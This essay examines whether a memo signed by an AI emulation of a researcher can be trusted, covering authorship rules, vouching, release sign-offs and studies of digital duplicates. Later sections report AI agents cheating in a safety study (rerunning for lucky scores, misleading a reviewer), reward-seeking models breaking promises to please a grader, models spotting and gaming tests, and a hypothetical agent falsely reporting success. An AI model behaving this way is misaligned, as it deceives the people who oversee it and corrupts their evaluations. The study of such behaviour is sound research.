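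The word "inspired" was perhaps accurate, since the company said the system drew on published work. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that this defence was "garbage", because the names were used to make the feedback seem more credible and implied an endorsement that nobody had given. Kaag's own chatbot, for a company called Rebind, discusses Thoreau's *Walden* with readers. He recorded 30 hours of commentary for it under contract, and it uses his remarks word for word. It may answer a question with the wrong remark, but Kaag did make the remark and agreed to its use.

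Medical journals have long had a rule for a similar problem. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), advises editors to require written permission from everyone a paper thanks, because readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement of the data and conclusions. If a line of thanks can mislead readers this way, a memo that sounds like a particular researcher and has his name at the top surely can too.

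Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, work towards an international consensus on digital duplicates. They propose judging each use by its possible harms, by its proportionality and by four further values: information permission (roughly, consent), transparency (roughly, disclosure), authenticity and appropriate access. They also want people to treat a duplicate as a tool for a specific context, and they let the relative weight of the four values vary by field.

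This fits the manager's company well. The original might let colleagues use the emulation to criticise their drafts but object to its approving releases, so the company should ask him about each use. Even if he agreed to every use, he could still never have seen the memo. An honest heading on the memo would therefore disclose more than that an AI system wrote it. "Written by an emulation of this researcher, who has not read it" would stop most readers from assuming that he stands behind the 94%.

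### Who answers for published research

Journals and professional societies have had to decide who is responsible for work produced by AI. ICMJE requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or critically revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. Its present rules exclude chatbots as authors because chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". It added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026), and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI's help.

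The original would not qualify as an author of the memo either, because he contributed to it only through his earlier papers and has not approved it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also bars citing AI-generated material as a primary source. A medical researcher who wanted to report the 94% would have to go to the labelled cases and the test results, which are the evidence for it.

These rules don't require each author to understand everything. An author should be able to identify which colleagues are responsible for which parts and have confidence in their integrity. This suits large collaborations such as Hardwig's charm experiment, where many of the 99 authors could not have explained a given number in the paper but could have found a colleague who could. If an emulation did the sampling, the authors need someone else who has examined that work closely enough to answer for it.

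ICMJE bases its exclusion on an inability to take responsibility, so someone could argue for an exception if a brain emulation turned out to have this ability. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, leaves less room for such an argument because it requires every author to be "an identifiable human being", according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

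In June 2026, mathematicians issued a similar statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It holds that responsibility for the correctness of published results "remains exclusively with the human authors" and that automated systems should receive neither credit nor responsibility. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and thousands of people have signed it.

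OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the unit distance problem, a famous question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the blog had named the researchers who prompted and checked the proof, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then objected that the whole company had achieved the result.

A byline normally identifies both who produced the work and who will answer for it. OpenAI's byline names an organisation readers can write to, but nobody who checked the argument. ICMJE would not accept this from a group of human researchers, because it asks a group to identify the members who can take responsibility.

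Another arrangement appeared in February 2026, when four physicists posted a paper with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a further author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett note in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that people hailed this as the first time an AI tool had been an author. The arrangement reverses proxy assertion, with a person standing in for a system. But "on behalf of" leaves open whether Weil had checked the physics himself, which readers would need to know before relying on the paper.

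Having no one to vouch for a claim matters less in mathematics than it would for the memo, because anyone with enough skill and time can check a proof, whoever wrote it. Checking can be slow, though. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that a six-dimensional sphere has what mathematicians call a complex structure, and he published a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Experts told Quanta Magazine that agreement on the proof would take some time, and Alpöge admitted that he had written it up badly. The manager is worse off than his readers because she can't tell from the memo whether the labels are right.

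A conference could ask authors for more than a name, such as a video in which one of them explains the work. This would give reviewers some evidence that a human could answer their questions, though the author might rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A company could get better evidence by having whoever vouches for the memo take questions in person. It would also have to ask what she had checked, since someone can explain a sampling method well without having looked at the sample.

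### Signing without checking

Courts have considered what a signature means when the signer relied on AI. The Drug and Device Law Blog discusses *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about a Minnesota law against deepfakes. The state's expert on AI and misinformation had used AI to prepare his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. In January 2025 the court excluded the whole declaration and refused to accept a corrected version.

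The errors were in the citations, so the expert's opinions about deepfakes might still have been correct. But he had signed under penalty of perjury, and the judge wrote that this was "not a mere formality". Courts rely on such signatures because they assume the signer has taken care. This expert normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he hadn't done so here. A reader who knew only his usual standards would have been misled about this document, and the same could happen to the manager if the original signed the memo in a hurry.

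In an earlier bankruptcy case, *In re Celsius Network*, an expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had generated within 72 hours at his instruction. He estimated that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. He took longer to read the report than to generate it, but he had not reviewed the sources it cited, and the court excluded it. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, by contrast, an expert reached his conclusions about a hammer from decades of experience and asked ChatGPT only afterwards, and the court allowed his opinions.

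The Drug and Device Law Blog argues that invented citations distract from the real problem, which is that an expert who repeats a program's opinions is no longer giving his own. This fairly describes the Celsius report. The blog would also exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate the algorithm, which it considers impossible for most large language models. That seems too strict, at least outside a courtroom. An engineer can count the flagged answers in the log and report the total as her own finding without understanding how the emulation produced its memo.

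### What a sign-off adds

So far, anyone vouching for the 94% has mainly had to check enough of the evidence to stand behind the figure. Signing off with "This evaluation is adequate for release" is different because it permits the company's staff to release the model, which they may not do beforehand. Philosophers of language call such utterances declarations because they change a situation when the right person makes them, as when someone appoints a president of a chess club.

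Accuracy alone cannot authorise a release. A spectator at a tennis match may see better than the umpire that a ball was out, but only the umpire's call decides the point, even when it is wrong. Similarly, the emulation might be right that the evaluation is adequate, but releasing the model on its word could still break the company's rules. If an authorised person approved an inadequate evaluation, staff who then released the model would have had permission, and the signer would have to answer for the mistake.

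An evidential theorist could reply that companies give this power to particular people only because they expect those people to judge well. If the emulation made fewer mistakes, the company could give it the power instead. For example, a board could adopt a rule that staff may release any model whose evaluation the emulation approves. The emulation's approval would then have the same effect as an official's signature.

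But the directors would be responsible for that rule. They would have accepted in advance every approval the emulation gave, including approvals of models that didn't exist when they voted. To do so reasonably, they would need to know how often it approves inadequate evaluations, how bad those mistakes could be, and who could stop a release if something unexpected came up. Test results would help with the first question but wouldn't settle the other two, and a good record on small models might not hold for larger ones.

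Sparrow and Flenady point out that even when experts can confirm that a machine works reliably, other people also have a say in its use. Their example is predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. Even if the forecasts track something real, whether they justify arrests in an already heavily policed community depends partly on the history and purpose of policing. When a company releases a model, people outside the company will bear some of the harm from deceptive answers. An emulation's accuracy does not settle how much of that harm the company may impose on them.

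For these reasons, nobody can vouch for a sign-off in quite the same way as a finding. If the original checks the 94% and says he stands by it, he makes the same claim the emulation made. If he instead says that the emulation has excellent judgment about evaluations, he is recommending the emulation, and the model still has no approval. Someone with the authority to approve the model must do so in their own name, and they may treat the emulation's view as advice.

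### Signing the memo

The manager may get further by morning than she expects, because a voucher doesn't have to repeat the research. An engineer could first compare the memo with the logs to confirm that the test flagged 940 of 1,000 deceptive answers, then look for the 1,000 cases in the material used to build the test. A program would find exact copies in seconds. A person would have to check for reworded copies, but this wouldn't take long. If 400 of the 1,000 cases came from that material, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them with a probability of about 99.4% (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

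If she found one, she would search for the rest and remove them. The figure would then fall to 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The engineer can sign off on this figure as a description of how the test performed on 600 cases that were not used to build it.

The engineer may not be able to judge whether the labels are right or whether the cases resemble those the released model will meet, so the manager needs the original or another expert for that. Suppose the original reads the sampling plan and 60 of the labelled answers, chosen at random, and agrees with every label. If 5% or more of the labels were wrong, he would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors. He could then sign a statement that he has examined the sampling plan and 60 of the labels and considers 90% a fair estimate for cases of this kind. He would also have an answer if a director later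 asked why anyone believed the labels. He should not sign for the logs, because it was the engineer who checked them.

The developer can add which version of the emulation wrote the memo, what instructions it had, and how many other versions of the memo it produced. If it produced 49 others and most rejected the evaluation, the manager has reason to give the emulation's approval less weight, but this does not affect the engineer's count.

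None of these signatures permits the release. Suppose the company's rules reserve that decision for its head of safety. She would read the corrected figure, the original's statement and the emulation's reasons for thinking the evaluation adequate. She would also notice that nobody has measured how often the test flags honest answers as deceptive. Her signature would mean that she had judged the remaining risks acceptable for this release and would answer to the board if they were not. If she could not make that judgment by morning, she could approve a small trial that the company could stop at any time, or delay the release until somebody had measured that error rate.

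## Does an expert's reliability carry over to an emulation?

If the original and an engineer have time to check the memo, the manager can rely on what they sign. Often they won't have time, and she will know only that the memo came from a copy of a researcher she trusts. An evidential theorist might offer her this argument:

1. The original is reliable on questions of this kind.
2. The emulation resembles the original.
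3. So the emulation is reliable on questions of this kind.

An expert's reliability carries over to an emulation only if the emulation resembles him in whatever makes him reliable. A photocopy of a good map is as useful as the original because it preserves the distances. A drawing of an imaginary town in the same lettering and colours also resembles the map, but nobody could use it to find their way.

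### Resemblances that come apart

The expert's reliability probably depends on habits that his papers don't record. Suppose he always checks whether any of the cases were used to build the test before he reports a detection rate. He seldom mentions this check because readers take it for granted. An emulation trained on text could learn from his papers how he words his caveats without learning to make the check.

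The expert's papers also leave out the results he discarded. He may have abandoned half his findings after a second look, but the training text consists mainly of the ones he kept. An emulation could therefore learn to report whatever it finds, even though the expert was very cautious.

The emulation might share the expert's opinion that most tests for deception are too easy, yet fail to notice when a particular test is. It might know the published literature better than he does, but know nothing about the failed experiments he has described only to friends. Honesty is at least as hard to copy from text. Hardwig wanted experts to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and a good imitation of the expert's prose will seem to show all three qualities even if nobody ran the test it describes.

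In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored several kinds of resemblance separately. They gave language models a person's earlier posts or messages, or the background and speeches of a character in a novel, and tested whether the models could pick out or write what came next. The models were best at matching vocabulary and opinions and weak at recalling details from the person's history. An emulation with these strengths and weaknesses could argue for an expert's opinions in his own words but get his results wrong.

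A brain emulation should keep the original expert's habits as well as his opinions. But some of his reliability may come from his surroundings, such as students who rerun his analyses and a colleague who always asks about the sampling. A faithful copy working alone at high speed would have none of this help, though nobody can yet measure how that would affect its reliability.

The emulation could agree with the original researcher on most questions and still disagree on the ones that matter most to the manager. Suppose they give the same answer to 880 of 1,000 questions, of which 900 are routine and 100 are the unusual ones for which the company wanted this researcher. The 120 disagreements could include all 100 unusual questions.

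### How closely models imitate particular people

Researchers have measured how well language models imitate individuals, but mostly with survey answers and prose. The studies described here, which use survey answers and Daniel Dennett's prose, bear on the second step of the argument, that the emulation resembles the original. They do not test whether an emulation's research findings are true.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on the works of Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without choosing the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing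 and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

The experts were judging which answer was Dennett's, so a false answer in his manner could pass the test as easily as a true one. The same would apply to a current model, though it would probably fool more of the experts than GPT-3, which is long out of date.

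Later studies use surveys, which allow exact scoring. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, preferences and reasoning. They gave each person's answers to a language model, which then answered further questions as that person. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, the researchers asked them the further questions again at least two weeks later. The model's accuracy was 71.72%. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy, so the model reached about 88% of their consistency.

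Random answers scored 59.17%, because a random answer on a scale is often near the right one. The model covered a little over half the distance from that score to people's consistency with their own answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The researchers compared models given different amounts of information about each person. An accuracy of 1 is a perfect match, and an imitation that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had imitations that also gave higher answers than other imitations.

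| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. The full set of answers improved the correlation, so it helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is weak. The detailed imitations were also closer, on average, to the same model with no information about the person than to the people themselves.

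This matters for the memo because a company wants a particular researcher mostly for the judgments where he differs from everyone else. If the emulation drifts back towards the underlying model on those judgments, the manager can learn little about them from his name on the memo.

However, an imitation can be a poor copy and still be a good source. Toubia and colleagues showed people a high or a low number, then asked them to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates moved towards the number they had seen, but 98.8% of the imitations gave the right answer, 54. If the expert often makes arithmetic mistakes, the manager would be better off with an emulation that doesn't copy them.

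Newer models have not clearly become better copies. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the tasks from Twin-2K-500 with several of them, and the best reached 72.0%. One model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 effects that psychologists find in people, while the others reproduced five to seven. Correlations on single questions were still mostly below 0.30.

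*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports better results from a long-running German household survey. For each of 500 people, the researchers gave models up to 766 of the person's answers and tested them on 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, but these came from different models, so which copy is better depends on the measure. In one comparison, removing everything about the person lowered a model's accuracy from about 76% to 65%.

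Personal information helped much more here than in Peng and colleagues' studies, probably in part because many of the German questions concern housing, work, income or migration, where one answer can often be inferred from another. For example, someone who says she owns her home probably doesn't pay rent. Only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Inferring a researcher's circumstances from other facts about him would tell the manager little about how the researcher would judge an evaluation.

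A company would more likely build its emulation from writing than from survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the social media posts of 125 people and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. The answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. The models also did worse with unusual people than with typical ones. For example, GPT-4's average error for openness to new experience was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but its error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

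These models are old, and a typical person's posts came to fewer than 900 words. A researcher with thirty papers provides far more text to learn from. Gu and colleagues' benchmark of how AI researchers reason is closer to the manager's case, but it also measures how closely a model resembles the researchers, not whether its claims are true.

### The system's own record in research

An imitation trained on text may get most of its answers from the underlying language model, so the manager could ask how good that model is at research, regardless of which expert it imitates.

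Some evidence comes from safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten faults in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. For each fault, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents.

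The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

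This impressive record shows that the agents can find methods that work, but it doesn't show how often their statements are true. A chemist who tries 150 compounds and finds one good drug has done well, but you would have been foolish to believe her if she had said that each one worked. Chen and colleagues did not have to believe the agents, because a separate program scored every method. The manager has to decide whether to believe a report, so she needs to know how often the emulation reports false findings.

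The study provides a little evidence on this. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. These rates are low, but they exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

The results also show why a good finding may not justify a sign-off. Each method had to pass a check for serious damage to the model's other abilities, and all ten main methods passed. But scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them. The test was too small for the check to rule out drops of that size. An official who approved a method for release because it had passed could therefore have approved a model that was noticeably worse at following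 instructions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the harder programming tasks for running finished models. The manager would have to decide which of these tasks an evaluation for deception most resembles, and she may need an expert to tell her.

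An agent's completion rate also differs from the error rate in its reports. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 programming tasks and succeed at 25. The first reports every failure, so all its reports of success are true. The second reports success on 15 of its failures as well, so only 25 of its 40 reports of success are true, or about 63%. The first agent is a much better source than the second, although they are equally good at programming.

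Examples that a company chooses to publish are even less useful as a track record. When OpenAI described how GPT-5 had helped scientists, it called the cases curated illustrations, not a systematic sample. It also warned that the model could produce proofs that only appeared plausible.

### When nobody can check the answer

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Deciding whether an evaluation is adequate for release is this kind of work, and there is a particular reason to doubt that a system's success on checkable tasks will carry over to it.

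Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program, scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so no one can tell from a good record which kind a model is.

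In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping an explicit promise.

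A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So during training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what the documents said about the grader.

These were intermediate versions of an older model, without the safety training that a released model receives, and the figures come from one artificial situation. Across 14 programming tests, the versions also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking training can produce a reward-seeker, but not that any particular emulation is one.

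Suppose the manager's emulation runs on such a model. It could build an excellent record on questions with known answers, because there the grader rewards the truth. But when graders had to judge whether an evaluation was adequate, they could reward only what looked right to them, so the emulation might have learned to write approvals that persuade people. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seekers fail where alignment matters most, because they pursue what looks correct when the grader is flawed, and nothing ties their behaviour to what the developers intended when there is no grader.

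If the manager learned that the emulation was a reward-seeker, she would have a defeater for its sign-off. This discovery would not show that the evaluation was inadequate, but the emulation's record would support its approval much less than she had thought. She would have less reason to doubt the 94% figure than the sign-off, provided that the emulation expected someone to compare the figure with the logs.

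If nobody has tested the emulation for reward-seeking, the experiment on o3 by itself gives her a fairly weak reason for doubt, since it concerns other models. She should be more doubtful if the company has trained the emulation heavily on scores from graders who couldn't tell a good evaluation from a convincing one.

She might reply that human researchers also want approval from journals and funders. They do, but colleagues who have worked with the original for years have seen how he behaves when nobody is likely to check. The emulation could have learned his frank style from his papers, and a habit of pleasing graders from its later training.

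### Checking a proof by machine

Readers can accept some findings with very little trust in whoever produced them. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles in which you give each of many items a value, and every rule links two items so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where you can satisfy nearly all the rules at once from those where you can satisfy hardly any. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many famously difficult ones.

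OpenAI also released the proof in the formal language of Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Anyone with the files can run the check. If Lean accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether the author was a careful mathematician, an emulation of one, or a model optimizing only for its score.

A reader still has to trust Lean and the computer that runs it, but many people have used and examined Lean for other proofs. The more interesting risk is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. For example, someone could define a set of numbers that are both even and odd, and prove in Lean that every one of them is greater than a million. The proof would be correct because no such numbers exist, but nobody would learn anything from it. Before anyone relies on OpenAI's proof, somebody has to compare its formal definitions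 of the puzzles and of NP-hardness with the usual ones. This requires expertise, so most readers will take an expert's word for it. But comparing definitions is much less work than checking a long proof, and several experts can do it independently.

A machine's check covers less of what people want to know in the manager's case. A program can count the answers the test flagged, but it can't confirm that the labels are right or that the cases are representative. To have a program check the sign-off, the company would first have to define "adequate for release" precisely enough for the program to apply it, and writing that definition would take most of the judgment the company wanted from an expert.

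### A test for the emulation

The manager needs to know how often the emulation reports true findings, reports false ones, and approves inadequate evaluations. The company could measure all three by giving the emulation questions that nobody can answer yet but that independent researchers will later settle.

For the findings, an outside team could collect several hundred claims of the kind that appear in memos, such as "this test detects at least 90% of deceptive answers in new cases". The emulation would investigate each claim with its usual tools and say whether it would report the claim. The company would lock away these decisions before the outside team collected the new cases, much as Chen and colleagues froze each agent's description of its method before anyone saw the results. The correct answers would not exist yet, so the emulation could not have found them in its training text.

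The outside team should work without seeing the emulation's answers, and the emulation should not be able to tell which of its answers will count. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and choose whatever they think the testers want. The company could avoid this by mixing the questions into the emulation's ordinary work and drawing lots afterwards to decide which ones the outside team will settle. The emulation could not then tell which answers will count, because nobody would have chosen them yet.

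The company should also give the same questions to the underlying language model without the original's writings. If the model does just as well, the emulation's likeness to the original has added nothing to its reliability. The original could also answer a sample of the questions, so that the manager would know whether the original's reliability carries over to the emulation.

Suppose that 200 of the claims turn out to be true and 200 false, and that the emulation reported 180 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. Its rates would be 90% and 30%, which she could put into Bayes' rule. With 200 false claims, the margin of error on the 30% would be about six percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this emulation from one as careful as the original expert, if he reports 10% of false claims.

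**Sign-offs** need a separate score, because an emulation could be excellent at measuring detection rates and poor at deciding which rates are good enough. The company would have to write down beforehand what sort of release it had in mind and which mistakes would be worst. Independent reviewers would then spend weeks on each evaluation that the emulation had judged in minutes, and decide whether it met that standard. They would have to examine the evaluations that the emulation rejected as well as those it approved. The company could plant faults in some of the evaluations, such as 400 cases that the test's builders had already used, and the reviewers would not have to argue about whether those faults were there.

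The score for sign-offs will be less certain than the score for findings. Thorough reviews are expensive, so the company might identify only 60 inadequate evaluations. If the emulation approved three of them, its observed rate of wrong approvals would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. The reviewers may also disagree about some evaluations because they weigh the harms differently. The company should record these disagreements, since a majority vote would hide them from the manager.

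She can't run this test by morning. The company would have to run it before giving her the emulation, and again whenever an engineer moved the emulation to a different language model.
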